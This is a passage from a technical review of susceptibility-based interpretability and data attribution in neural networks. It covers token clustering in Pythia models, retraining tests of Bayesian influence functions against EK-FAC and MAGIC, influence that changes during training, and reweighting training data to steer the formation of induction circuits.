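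The algorithm avoids the distortion of projecting points into two or three dimensions, but it still depends on distances between near neighbours, which small sampling errors can affect. The published steps also set no upper limit on an accepted cluster's conductance, so an accepted cluster may not have a sharp boundary. The researchers found the results robust to reasonable changes in the settings, but note that other settings could move the cluster boundaries.

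The average cluster has 976 tokens. If no token belongs to two clusters, the 510 clusters contain about 498,000 tokens, or 64% of the sample.

### What the clusters contain

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote a description of each cluster, and the researchers reviewed the descriptions by hand. They then drew 30 tokens at random from each of twelve clusters and judged whether each token fitted a common theme, leaving unclear cases out of the score. The table gives five of the results.

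| Tokens in the cluster | Size | Tokens that fit the theme |
|---|---|---|
| "be" after "to" | 330 | 29 of 30 |
| Closing angle bracket of an HTML tag | 183 | 29 of 30 |
| Months and seasons | 312 | 24 of 26 |
| Variable names at the start of equations, often after "Let" | 1,737 | 23 of 30 |
| Capital letters in names and abbreviations | 5,122 | 15 of 27 |

In seven of the twelve clusters, including every one the researchers chose at random, more than 90% of the tokens fitted the common theme. The researchers chose others for their widely varied tokens, which make a theme harder to find, or as good examples of meaning or grammar. The sample is too small to give a precise figure for all 510 clusters, and the two largest clusters in the table have the lowest scores.

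The scores also depend on how broad the stated theme is. One cluster scored 93% on a theme that covers both closing HTML tags and citations, but the published list describes it only as the content of closing tags. The cluster mixes the "b" of a bold-text tag with the "b" of reference codes in medical papers, which suggests that token identity played some part. The list also contains one cluster marked as unclear and another with no description.

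Many of the 510 clusters share a pattern with others. Four consist mainly of the word "and" in lists or technical text. More than 100 cluster descriptions mention the DeepMind Mathematics dataset, a collection of computer-generated exercises that supplied only one in thirteen tokens. Its questions follow rigid templates such as "Let … be …" and "What is …", and such repetitive text probably forms tight clusters easily.

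Some clusters seem to belong together because one predicts the next. In HTML, separate clusters contain the opening angle bracket, the tag's name, attributes such as "class", the end of the opening tag and the start of the closing tag. Gordon and colleagues call such a chain a network of linked clusters, and describe similar ones for blocks of code and multiple-choice questions. They infer the links from the order of the tokens in text. Showing that the model's components depend on one another in the same order would require intervening on them.

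### Why similar tokens lie close together

If the clusters only grouped identical tokens, they would reveal little about the model. The researchers therefore looked for identical tokens in different clusters, and different tokens in the same one. They found both:

- An opening parenthesis after a function's name is in a different cluster from one that introduces a multiple-choice option.
- An asterisk that means multiplication is in a different cluster from one that marks italics.
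- The letters h, u, y, o and w share a cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign.
- The verbs "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject.

Gordon and colleagues explain this with the mode decomposition described earlier. They compare a cluster to a spectral line in physics, the strong response that occurs when light matches a molecule's natural frequency of vibration. A single token combines many modes, so it is an impure probe. But if the same mode is the main reason many tokens follow their contexts, and the components respond to that mode, its contribution moves all those tokens' points in the same direction.

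The simplified example of text after a full stop has a counterpart in the real model. At least eight clusters contain capitalised words that begin a sentence, and another contains line breaks that follow a sentence. However, no one can check whether a given cluster corresponds to one mode, because the modes of real text are unknown.

There is also a simpler explanation. The predictions of "be" after "needs to" and after "has to" probably use almost the same weights, so nearly any change to the weights would affect both losses in similar ways. The susceptibilities of the two predictions would then be close even if the sampled weights came from an arbitrary distribution.

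The researchers tested a version of this possibility by setting t to zero. This removes the loss from the sampling distribution and leaves only Gaussian noise around the trained weights. They ran the same clustering on the new values.

| | Local posterior (t = 3) | Gaussian noise (t = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the first principal component | 71% | 87% |
| Clusters found | 510 | 288 |
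| Average number of tokens per cluster | 976 | 567 |
| Average variety of tokens within a cluster (entropy) | 1.23 | 0.94 |

With noise alone, opening and closing quotation marks no longer had separate clusters, and the cluster for the opening bracket of HTML tags disappeared. The loss therefore contributes to the structure, particularly by distinguishing uses of the same token. But 288 clusters remained without it, so many groupings do not require a posterior shaped by the loss.

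The comparison uses only one strength of noise. At γ = 300, noise alone gives every weight a standard deviation of about 0.058. If this is large compared with the weights, the disturbed networks may predict text badly, and weaker noise might give a stronger baseline. Gordon and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no clear measure of a cluster's quality.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

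Sparse autoencoders are another way to look for patterns that a model has learned. They are small networks trained to rebuild a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, using only a few features at a time from a large dictionary. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the tokens that activate it.

None were available for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues used autoencoders that Lan and co-authors had trained on Pythia-70M, a larger model from the same family. They took three of its middle layers, each with a dictionary of 32,768 features. They defined a match between a cluster and a feature as follows:

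1. Take up to 30 tokens from the cluster, each with a window of about 60 tokens of surrounding text.
2. Count the feature as active on a token if its value there is at least 0.1 and in the top tenth of its values within the window.
3. Rank the features by their average value on the cluster's tokens. The first of the top-ranked features that is active on at least 80% of the tokens is the match.
4. As a check, calculate how often the same feature is active on tokens from 20 other clusters.

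For example, one feature was active on 93.3% of the sampled tokens in a cluster of opening parentheses after function names, and on 4.3% of tokens in other clusters. Under this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match, and almost all the matched features were active on fewer than 5% of tokens in other clusters.

The paper doesn't report how often a random group of tokens would match a feature, but one can estimate it. If a feature is active on 10% of tokens, the probability that it is active on at least 24 of 30 unrelated tokens is about 3 in 10¹⁹. Even with 98,304 features, a random group would almost never have a match.

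A more demanding comparison would group tokens by an obvious property, such as all occurrences of "usepackage". A dictionary of this size probably has features for many common words and symbols, so these groups might match as often as the clusters do. The 50.8% shows that the clusters are far from random, but without this comparison it doesn't show that susceptibilities find more than a simple sorting of tokens would.

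The published list shows which kinds of cluster have matches. The last two rows of the table use the researchers' own lists of examples.

| Clusters | Matched by a feature |
|---|---|
| All | 259 of 510 (51%) |
| Two-word and fixed phrases, such as "States" after "United" | 20 of 23 (87%) |
| More abstract patterns, such as variable names or comparison words | 3 of 18 (17%) |

Agreement is therefore strongest where the token and the word before it almost define the cluster, and weakest for clusters that group different tokens by function. One possible reason is that an autoencoder divides an abstract pattern among several features. If it has separate features for "will", "must" and "should", none is active on 80% of a cluster that contains all three. The mismatch between models, the use of only three layers and the 80% threshold could also hide real matches. Other unmatched clusters may mix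 tokens that have no common pattern, as the cluster of capital letters partly does.

Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate, because several features are usually active on one token but their algorithm assigns each token to a single cluster. If a token follows two patterns, its cluster may reflect one and its most active feature the other.

Some of the matches are also doubtful. One feature from layer 3 matches five clusters: "Let" at the start of a mathematics problem, the variable v after "Let", the LaTeX command "usepackage", the letter D in the names of certain functions, and a separator in Enron email addresses. The check against other clusters would rarely detect this problem, because a feature active on every token in 5 of 510 clusters is active on only about 1% of tokens in randomly chosen clusters.

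### The same clusters in larger models

Gordon and colleagues repeated the estimates for the same tokens on five larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each run took up to five days on 16 to 40 graphics processors.

The researchers took the 510 clusters from Pythia-14M and measured their conductance in new graphs of neighbours, each built from a larger model's susceptibilities. If a cluster depended on a quirk of the small model, its tokens would scatter in these graphs and its conductance would approach 1, as it does for random sets. The clusters' conductance stayed well below 1 in every model. Since each model had its own weights and sampling chains, the clusters are unlikely to be accidents of one run.

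This test cannot show what the larger models have learned beyond the small one. For example, tokens for an indentation of 24 spaces would probably stay close together in any model that processes them similarly, even if the rest of its behaviour is more sophisticated. Random sets are also a weak baseline. Comparing the clusters with sets of identical tokens would show whether they are tighter than surface similarity alone would predict.

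To look for new structure, the researchers also ran the clustering algorithm separately on each larger model.

| Weights in the model | Clusters found | Components measured |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 | 32 |
| 31 million | 358 | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 |

Almost all of these clusters followed recognisable patterns, but most of the patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M. A larger model presumably learns more patterns, so a method that worked equally well at every size should find more clusters in it. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the method may miss patterns in larger models because sampling more weights is harder, distances between vectors with more components are noisier, and responses to more modes blur the boundaries between clusters. They propose learning a dictionary of patterns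 from the susceptibility vectors, much as autoencoders do with activations, so that one token could belong to several patterns.

### Later work on larger models

Gordon and colleagues published the study at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and no independent group appears to have reproduced the clusters since. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that researchers have applied learning coefficients and related susceptibility methods to larger Pythia models, with up to 6.9 billion weights, and to a reward model with 9 billion. For the reward model, Wang and colleagues used losses on benchmark questions as observables, so their results describe the model's scores and do not map its components.

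Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, provide an outside test of an assumption behind the clusters, that the shape of the loss around a component reflects what the component does. To study how Pythia-1B matches nested brackets, they identified the responsible circuit by intervening on the network, then measured the loss around each of the network's 144 components at 154 checkpoints. When the curvature around a component changed between checkpoints, the effect of intervening on that component tended to change too, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. Most of this agreement came from a trend shared across the whole model. The study concerns curvature and learning coefficients, so it supports the assumption only in part and does not test the susceptibilities themselves.

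They also found that SGLD, with the usual pull towards the trained weights, moved each weight of Pythia-1B by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to preserve the predictions left the data with almost no influence on the samples. If the same happens in the smaller Pythia models, susceptibilities measured with the usual pull would describe networks that behave differently from the trained one. Those measured with the stronger pull would be close to the Gaussian control, which gave 288 clusters instead of 510. Comparing the predictions of the sampled networks with those of Pythia-14M would show whether that model has the same problem.

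## Retraining tests of Bayesian influence functions

The Bayesian influence function (BIF) estimates how the loss on a test example would change if the training data changed. Researchers can test this estimate by changing the data, retraining the model and comparing the estimated change in loss with the actual change. The clusters in the Pythia models group tokens with similar susceptibilities, but they don't provide a prediction that retraining could test.

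### How the test works

To get an effect larger than the noise between runs, researchers remove many training examples at once:

1. Estimate the influence τᵢ of every training example i on the loss on a test example.
2. Draw random subsets of the training data, often a hundred or more.
3. Predict the test loss for each subset by adding up the influences of the examples in it.
4. Train a new model on each subset and record its actual test loss.
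5. Rank the subsets by predicted loss and by actual loss, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

This correlation is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). It is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When there are several test examples, researchers average the scores. The word "linear" refers to the assumption in step 3 that the effects of single examples add up.

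Suppose the Gaussian-mean model has training observations −3, −1, 0 and 4, with mean 0, and the test observation is 1.5. The classical influence of a training observation y on the test loss is −1.5y, so the four influences are 4.5, 1.5, 0 and −6. There are six ways to keep two of the four observations.

| Observations kept | Sum of influences | Mean after retraining | Actual test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
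| −3 and −1 | 6 | −2 | 6.125 |
| −3 and 0 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| −1 and 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| −3 and 4 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 and 4 | −4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0 and 4 | −6 | 2 | 0.125 |

The rankings agree except in the last two rows, so the LDS is 0.94. The influences predict that a higher mean always lowers the loss, but in the last row the mean has moved past 1.5.

Kreer and colleagues instead calculate the score by ranking the test examples by predicted and actual loss for each subset, then averaging the correlations over the subsets. The two versions can give very different scores. Suppose we add a second test observation, 10, to the example. Its influences rank the six subsets perfectly, so the usual score, averaged over the two observations, is 0.97. The actual loss on 10 is always larger than the loss on 1.5, but the summed influences predict this for only three of the six subsets,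 so the second version of the score is 0.

The sums fail here because they leave out how hard each test example was to begin with. A method could also score well on the second version by identifying the hard test examples, without predicting the effect of any change in the data. Kreer and colleagues applied the same formula to every method they compared, but their scores are not on the same scale as those from the usual definition.

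### Image classifiers

The main experiment used ResNet-9, an image classifier with about 2 million weights, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Kreer and colleagues selected a fraction of the 47,500 training images as the attribution set, the images whose influences they would estimate. They then retrained the network 100 times on random subsets of this set, including each image with a probability between 0.1 and 0.7. The test examples were the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

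Kreer and colleagues compared the BIF with EK-FAC, TRAK and GradSim, the approximations to the classical influence function described earlier. They estimated the BIF from four chains of 100 draws, with t = 200 and γ = 10,000, and repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds.

Every method scored higher as the attribution set shrank. The BIF scored slightly higher than EK-FAC on small sets and slightly lower, within the margin of error, on large ones. Both had higher average scores than TRAK and GradSim at every set size. TRAK was designed to average over several trained networks and might have done better that way, but Kreer and colleagues gave each method only one.

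Within a single seed, the BIF, EK-FAC and GradSim scored similarly, but the scores changed substantially from one seed to the next. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions do not capture the true effect of single examples. A third possibility is that influences computed from one trained network are partly specific to that network, and so transfer unevenly to networks with other starting weights.

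The retraining runs were also short. The network that supplied the influences made eight passes over its data, but the retrained networks made only one, in minibatches of 1,024 images, after a warm-up on 2,500 separate images. With an attribution set of 4,750 images and an inclusion probability of 0.3, a subset has about 1,425 images, which fill one or two minibatches. On small sets, where the BIF had its advantage, the experiment measured the effect of very few training steps after the warm-up. Kreer and colleagues suggest that the BIF may do better because it is sensitive to the loss surface beyond second derivatives, but they cannot rule out a more mundane cause, such as the errors in EK-FAC's approximation.

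### Language models

For text, Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on Wikipedia articles. They trained 100 copies on random halves of 4,096 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, and predicted the losses on 256 other sequences. The BIF scored 0.110, EK-FAC 0.221 and GradSim 0.198, with standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.13. If these describe the spread over the 100 retrained models, the standard errors are about 0.01, and the BIF's deficit is too large to be chance. The BIF's score was also the best from a wide search over sampler settings, so a user who could not check the settings against retraining would probably get a lower score.

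Kreer and colleagues attribute the BIF's lower score to the sampler, and theory partly supports this. With t = 800 and γ = 50,000, the BIF's leading term is a classical influence function with damping of 62.5. This function resembles GradSim when damping is strong and the undamped formula that EK-FAC approximates when damping is weak. GradSim and EK-FAC both scored about 0.2, so an accurate estimate of the leading term should have scored about the same. Another possible cause is that the sampler moved only the attention weights, whereas fine-tuning changed all the weights.

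The reason to use the BIF on larger models is its speed. Kreer and colleagues timed the BIF and EK-FAC on Pythia models, using 400 training sequences, 18 prompts with completions and 2,000 draws. On the largest models, the BIF was about a hundred times faster and used the same peak GPU memory.

Most of that difference comes from EK-FAC's preparatory step, which fits the approximate Hessian to a million text samples. For the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, the fitted factors take up 41 GiB of disk space. Researchers can reuse these factors for every test example, so the gap narrows as the number of test examples grows. On ResNet-9, where the fit takes little compute, EK-FAC was about five times faster.

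| Test | BIF compared with EK-FAC | BIF compared with other methods |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, small attribution sets | Slightly higher score | Higher than TRAK and GradSim |
| ResNet-9, large attribution sets | Slightly lower score, within the margin of error | Higher than TRAK and GradSim |
| Pythia-14M, fine-tuning | 0.110 against 0.221 | Lower than GradSim (0.198) |
| Run time on ResNet-9 | About five times slower | |
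| Run time on the largest Pythia models, few test examples | About a hundred times faster | |

Nobody has measured the accuracy of Bayesian influence functions on the larger models where they are faster. Kreer and colleagues did not retrain those models because it would have taken too much compute. Their timing runs used t = 30 and γ = 300, and Ji and colleagues found that SGLD with the usual pull toward the trained weights can still move the weights of a billion-weight model far enough to change its predictions.

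The BIF also gives more detailed results than EK-FAC on text. One set of draws yields the influence of each training token on each test token, whereas EK-FAC, as Kreer and colleagues ran it, gives the influence of a training token on a whole completion. Separating the test tokens with EK-FAC would require memory proportional to the sequence length.

In the model with 2.8 billion weights, the per-token BIF linked "She" with the French "elle", "3" with "three", and "objectives" with "goals" and "motives". The pairs are plausible, but Kreer and colleagues did not check them by retraining.

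The results were less convincing for whole sequences. Kreer and colleagues asked which of the 400 training sequences had most influence on a chatbot's description of its own objective function. Neither the BIF nor EK-FAC returned sequences that looked relevant to a reader. Much of the BIF's ranking came from matching or nearly matching tokens, such as full stops, or "service" in the training text and "services" in the answer. A count of shared words might produce a similar ranking, but the paper does not include that baseline.

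### Differentiating through the whole training run

In the same year, a different approach achieved nearly perfect scores. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the exact derivative of a test loss with respect to the weight on every training example, through every step of training. The unrolled differentiation described earlier carries the effect of one training example forward through the run. MAGIC works backwards:

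1. Train the model, saving enough intermediate states to reconstruct every step.
2. Compute the gradient of the test loss with respect to the final weights.
3. Go back one step. Work out how much the weight on each example in that minibatch affected the test loss through this step, and add the result to the example's total.
4. Convert the gradient into one with respect to the state before the step, and repeat until the start of the run.

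One backward pass gives the influence of every training example on one test loss.

Ilyas and Engstrom also fix the starting weights and the order of the minibatches, and ask how one particular model would have turned out with different data, rather than how models turn out on average. They do this because no function of the data can predict the chance differences between runs. For example, if chance and the choice of subset contribute equally to the variance of the test loss, even a perfect prediction of the average outcome has a correlation of only 0.71 with single runs.

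With a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images removed from a ResNet-9 run, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, against about 0.25 for the better of TRAK and EK-FAC. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, and the other methods did no better than chance. Part of this gap arises because MAGIC predicts the outcome of a single training run, while TRAK and EK-FAC estimate average behaviour over runs. MAGIC's score also falls as the removed share grows towards 20%, because its prediction is linear in the data weights.

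A separate implementation in *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library, confirmed the result. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and compared predictions for 50 test items with results from 400 retrained models.

| Method | What it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the run, with constant curvature in each | 0.387 |
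| EK-FAC | One checkpoint and an approximate inverse Hessian | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | One checkpoint and compressed gradients | 0.184 |

Quirke and colleagues did not test the BIF, and Kreer and colleagues did not test MAGIC. Both teams tested EK-FAC, but they used different models and different versions of the LDS, so their EK-FAC scores can't be used to compare the BIF with MAGIC. The BIF has matched one of the better single-checkpoint methods, and such methods perform much worse than MAGIC.

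MAGIC has two limitations that a single-checkpoint method avoids. It needs the training run itself, so it cannot be applied to the pretraining of a model whose developer published only the final weights. It also needs a new backward pass for each test example, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Covering the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would therefore take the compute of 30,000 to 50,000 training runs.

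*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by calculating influences for weighted combinations of test examples. One backward pass gives the weighted sum of the influences for the test examples in a combination. After B passes, the method estimates each test example's influences by projecting them onto the B measured combinations. The paper shows that the LDS of these estimates is roughly the length of the projection divided by the length of the true influence vector. For example, if the projection keeps 64% of the squared length, the LDS is about 0.8. On a ResNet-9 and a language model with 92 million weights, the estimates beat those of other methods given the same amount of computation.

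MAGIC's near-perfect scores come from short runs, many of them fine-tuning, and may not extend to full pretraining. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the gradient MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At 0.4%, it grows by a factor of about 10¹⁷ over 10,000 steps. In one run, a quarter of the scores were not finite numbers. Clipping the gradient removed those values, but the clipped scores did not reliably predict the results of retraining. The LDS was 0.217 and 0.168 on two seeds, neither distinguishable from zero with only 12 subsets.

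### Influence that changes during training

An influence estimated at the final checkpoint may differ from the influence the same example had earlier. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predict this from singular learning theory. Suppose that during training the posterior is split between two regions of weight space, U and V, with probabilities π and 1 − π. The covariance of two losses is then the average covariance within the regions plus

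π(1 − π) × (drop in the loss on i from U to V) × (drop in the loss on j from U to V)

The added term is largest when π is one half. If moving from U to V lowers the loss on i by 1.5 and on j by 0.6, the term is 0.225 at π = 0.5, but only 0.043 at π = 0.05. If the move lowers the loss on one example and raises it on the other, the term is negative. Influence can therefore peak or change sign while a network reorganises.

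This argument applies to a posterior that covers both regions. The local posterior would include the extra term only if the regions were near each other. The covariance within a region can also change as the checkpoint moves, and that alone can change the sign of an influence.

Lee and colleagues tested the prediction on a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight objects. The objects form a hierarchy, with animals and plants at the top, mammals and birds below them, and individual kinds such as dog and cat at the bottom. Such a network is known to learn the broad distinctions first. They estimated the influence of the dog example on the others at many points during training. They also retrained the network without the dog and recorded how the losses on the other objects differed at each step.

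While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the dog example lowered the loss on the sparrow. When the network began to separate mammals from birds, the dog example raised that loss, and the effect peaked as the distinction formed. The retraining runs, the BIF, and a formula derived for this network all gave similar curves. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues found that removing examples for short periods changed the losses most when the removal coincided with the peak in the BIF.

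This agreement is weaker evidence for the BIF than it seems. Lee and colleagues chose the sampler settings that correlated best with the retraining results. Those settings generally had a high γ, which brings the BIF close to the simple product of two gradients. The damped classical formula, computed at each checkpoint, gave a similar pattern. The experiment supports the claim that influence changes over training, but it doesn't show that only a Bayesian method can detect the change.

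For language models, Lee and colleagues grouped tokens from the Pile into the structural classes that Baker and colleagues used, such as induction patterns and delimiters. They then averaged the BIF, normalised as a correlation, over token pairs for each pair of classes. In the Pythia models, induction tokens began to help one another at about step 128. This influence grew until about step 30,000 and then fell, which matches an earlier study of when the induction circuit forms and fades. Opening and closing delimiters helped each other very early in training, but soon afterwards hurt each other. Lee and colleagues did not retrain the Pythia models to check these curves, but they did test the timing of induction in a smaller model trained from scratch.

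Given these results, an attribution from the final checkpoint is best read as an estimate of how the finished model would respond to a little more of some data. It does not describe how those data contributed to the model's development, and its sign can be the opposite of their earlier effect. Methods that add up effects over a whole run can also miss an example's role in development, since one that helped early and hurt later can receive a total near zero. That total is still the right quantity for predicting the final loss, and MAGIC's scores suggest that it can be accurate.

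### Whether the posterior can stand in for training

Kreer and colleagues expect the BIF to predict retraining to the extent that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), training on random minibatches, approximates Bayesian inference. They cite two papers on this approximation. In 2017, Stephan Mandt, Matthew Hoffman and David Blei analysed SGD with a constant step size. After settling near a minimum, SGD keeps moving around it, and with a suitable step size the distribution of its positions approximates a posterior. In 2021, Chris Mingard and co-authors trained classifiers many times and found that SGD tended to reach functions with high probability under a Bayesian posterior. Neither paper measured how training responds to a change in the data.

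The posterior can predict an average response without matching the distribution that SGD produces. For a bowl-shaped loss with curvature a in one direction, the posterior's variance in that direction is 1/(ta). SGD with step size η and minibatches of m examples settles at a variance of about ησ²/(2am), where σ² is the variance of the gradient across examples. If the model can represent the true distribution, σ² equals a at the minimum, so SGD's variance is about η/(2m) whatever the curvature. SGD then spreads equally in all directions, while the posterior spreads furthest in flat ones.

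The average weight, however, follows the minimum in both cases, so when the data change it moves as the classical formula predicts. A posterior covariance can therefore give the right average response even if the posterior misdescribes the variation between trained models. The same calculation shows that the fluctuations of ordinary training can't replace the sampler, because the covariance of two losses under SGD would be proportional to the product of their gradients, without the inverse Hessian.

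This argument assumes that training has converged, but early stopping prevents convergence in flat directions. Suppose gradient descent runs for a total time T, the number of steps multiplied by the step size, and new data exert a small constant push on a weight with curvature a. The weight moves by (1 − e^(−aT))/a per unit of push, while the posterior average moves by 1/(a + γ/t). The table uses T = 10.

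| Curvature a | Posterior, no pull | Posterior, γ/t = 0.1 | Gradient descent, stopped at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 6.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.1 | 9.5 |

Without the pull, the posterior greatly overstates the response in flat directions. With γ/t close to 1/T, the posterior approximates early stopping fairly well. The local posterior may therefore describe a partly trained network better than the full posterior would, although researchers do not choose γ this way. A single γ also suits only simple gradient descent, because optimisers such as Adam scale the step for each weight separately, so each weight in effect has its own T.

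Other features of training have no counterpart in the posterior. The posterior does not depend on the order of the training data, but Lee and colleagues found that an example's effect depends on when the network sees it. In a degenerate model, such as the earlier one with mean w², the point where training ends can also depend on the path it took. Lee and colleagues call the link between Bayesian learning and the dynamics of SGD the main theoretical gap in their work.

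### Perturbing a checkpoint and continuing training

The most direct check is to disturb a network at a checkpoint, continue training and measure what happens. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* does this with a one-layer transformer that learns addition modulo 97. The disturbance is to triple the weight decay (an optimiser setting that shrinks the weights towards zero) for 200 steps and then restore it.

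The experiment covered 114 checkpoints from 20 runs. Each checkpoint had three pairs of continuations, and each pair had one continuation with the disturbance and one without. Both continuations in a pair used the same minibatches, so they differed only in the disturbance. The minibatches differed across the three pairs. The response was the difference in log test loss between the two continuations 500 steps later.

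The main statistic is the share of the variance in responses that comes from differences between checkpoints rather than between continuations of one checkpoint. It excludes differences between whole runs. The share was 0.934 after 500 steps (95% interval 0.894 to 0.967), 0.594 after 1,000 and 0.531 after 2,000. The response still depended on the checkpoint, but random variation between continuations grew faster than the differences between checkpoints.

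The study then tested whether fifteen measurements of a checkpoint's weights, activations and gradients could predict its response. Within a run, the measurements improved on predictions from the loss and the size of the weights, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.46 on held-out runs. Adding the measurements also reduced the difference in response between matched checkpoints from different runs by 16.1%, but a placebo that shuffled the measurements' extra information between runs did at least as well 30% of the time. In a check with artificial signals, the test could detect only signals about eight times as strong as the one present, so a weaker real effect remains possible.

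None of the fifteen measurements was a susceptibility, and the results come from one small task. They are relevant here because the paper objects that susceptibilities have no such continuation to check them against. Agreement between sampling chains can't replace that check, because it shows only that the sampler is consistent.

Retraining on subsets partly answers this objection for the BIF because it is an independent check. But those runs restarted from random weights, or from a pretrained model before fine-tuning. A closer test would start from w*, continue training on a slightly changed mixture with several minibatch orders, and compare the average response with the estimate.

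Such a test would need several continuations for each checkpoint. If data perturbations are as noisy as the weight-decay disturbance, even perfect predictions of each checkpoint's true average response would have a correlation of at most 0.97 with single measurements after 500 steps, and 0.73 after 2,000.

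## Reweighting data to produce a predicted change

The retraining tests in the previous section predicted the effect of a change in the data. One can also start from a desired effect and calculate which change in the data should produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call this patterning and describe it as the dual of interpretability. Several internal mechanisms can fit the same training data but behave differently on new inputs, and Wang and Murfet hope to use the data to choose among these mechanisms.

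### Inverting the response matrix

Suppose the response matrix χ has a row for each observable and a column for each kind of text. If dh lists small changes in the shares of text, and dμ lists the resulting changes in the observables' posterior averages, then, up to the factor t,

dμ = χ dh

Patterning solves this equation for dh. There are usually far more data points than observables, so many choices of dh give the same dμ. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, written χ†, selects the one with the smallest sum of squares:

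dh = χ† dμ

For example, suppose a single observable has responses of 3 and 4 to two kinds of text, and we want to raise it by 1. We could add 1/3 of the first kind alone or 1/4 of the second alone. The pseudo-inverse instead adds 0.12 of the first and 0.16 of the second, in proportion to the responses. This also raises the observable by 1, and the changes have a smaller sum of squares.

Small singular values cause trouble when two observables respond almost alike. Suppose that two attention heads have these responses:

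| | Court opinions | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Head B | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The singular values are 3.9, for changes that both heads share, and 0.1, for changes that separate them. Raising both heads' averages by 0.01 requires increasing the shares of court opinions and patents by 0.0026 each. Raising head A's average by 0.01 while lowering head B's by 0.01 requires increasing the share of court opinions by 0.1 and reducing that of patents by 0.1, changes about 39 times as large.

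The pseudo-inverse magnifies measurement errors by the same factor. The next table shows what happens if the sampler misestimates the two entries of 2.0.

| Estimate of the 2.0 entries | Change in each text to raise both heads | Court opinions and patents, to separate the heads | True effect of the separating change on head A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | +0.0026 | +0.1 and −0.1 | +0.01 |
| 1.95 | +0.0026 | +0.2 and −0.2 | +0.02 |
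| 1.85 | +0.0027 | −0.2 and +0.2 | −0.02 |

An error of 2.5% doubles the effect and an error of 7.5% reverses it, but neither alters the shared change much. As in this example, the response that all heads share dominates the response matrix of the two-layer language model, where the singular value of the first principal component is about 6.5 times that of the second.

Wang and colleagues repeat Elliott and Murfet's warning that the pseudo-inverse of a good estimate may be a poor estimate of the true pseudo-inverse. Ridge regularisation reduces this problem by replacing the multiplier 1/σ for each singular value σ with σ/(σ² + λ). With λ = 0.01, the multiplier for the separating change falls from 10 to 5, or from 20 to 4 if the estimate is 1.95. This limits how much errors in the estimate are amplified, but it cannot correct a wrong sign. The experiments below do not use ridge regularisation.

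### Speeding up or preventing the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the two-layer language model. As their target they chose the second principal component of the response matrix, which separates the heads of the induction circuit from the other heads. Induction tokens have strongly negative scores on this component. When the target is a principal direction of the response matrix, the pseudo-inverse returns the matching pattern in the data.

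1. They estimated the susceptibilities of all sixteen heads to enough training text for about 4,000 training steps.
2. They projected each token's sixteen values onto the second principal component.
3. They gave each token a weight in the training loss. Tokens with scores above 0 kept a weight of 1, tokens with scores below −2 got a weight a, and the weights of tokens in between varied linearly.
4. They trained new networks from scratch for up to about 20,000 steps, repeating the same text.

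They used four networks for each value of a (0, 1, 2 and 4). When a is 4, a token with a score of −1 has a weight of 2.5. To follow the circuit, they measured how much induction heads attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and how much previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one.

| Weight a | Induction heads in the new networks | Variance explained by the second principal component (one network each) |
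|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none form | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Form earlier, with higher scores | 2.88% |
| 4 | Form earlier, with higher scores; often three | 2.16% |

All the changes in timing were in the expected direction. Wang and Murfet show them as curves and do not estimate how many steps earlier the circuit formed. The intervention also had side effects. Networks trained with a = 0 had the highest loss on ordinary text, and their responses to word parts, word ends, numbers and left delimiters changed.

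The effects were not linear in the change in weight. Compared with ordinary training, setting a to 0, 2 and 4 changes the weights on the affected tokens in the proportions −1, +1 and +3. A linear response would therefore make the effects of 0 and 2 equal and opposite, and the effect of 4 three times that of 2. Instead, a = 0 made the final susceptibilities to induction patterns about ten times smaller, while 2 and 4 made them only slightly larger. This is plausible because extra weight adds little once a network has learned a pattern well.

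The theory also does not predict timing. Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities in the original trained network, but the new networks started from random weights and may not have come near that checkpoint. Wang and Murfet's token weights also differed from the pseudo-inverse solution, which would have reduced the weight of tokens with positive scores, mainly word ends.

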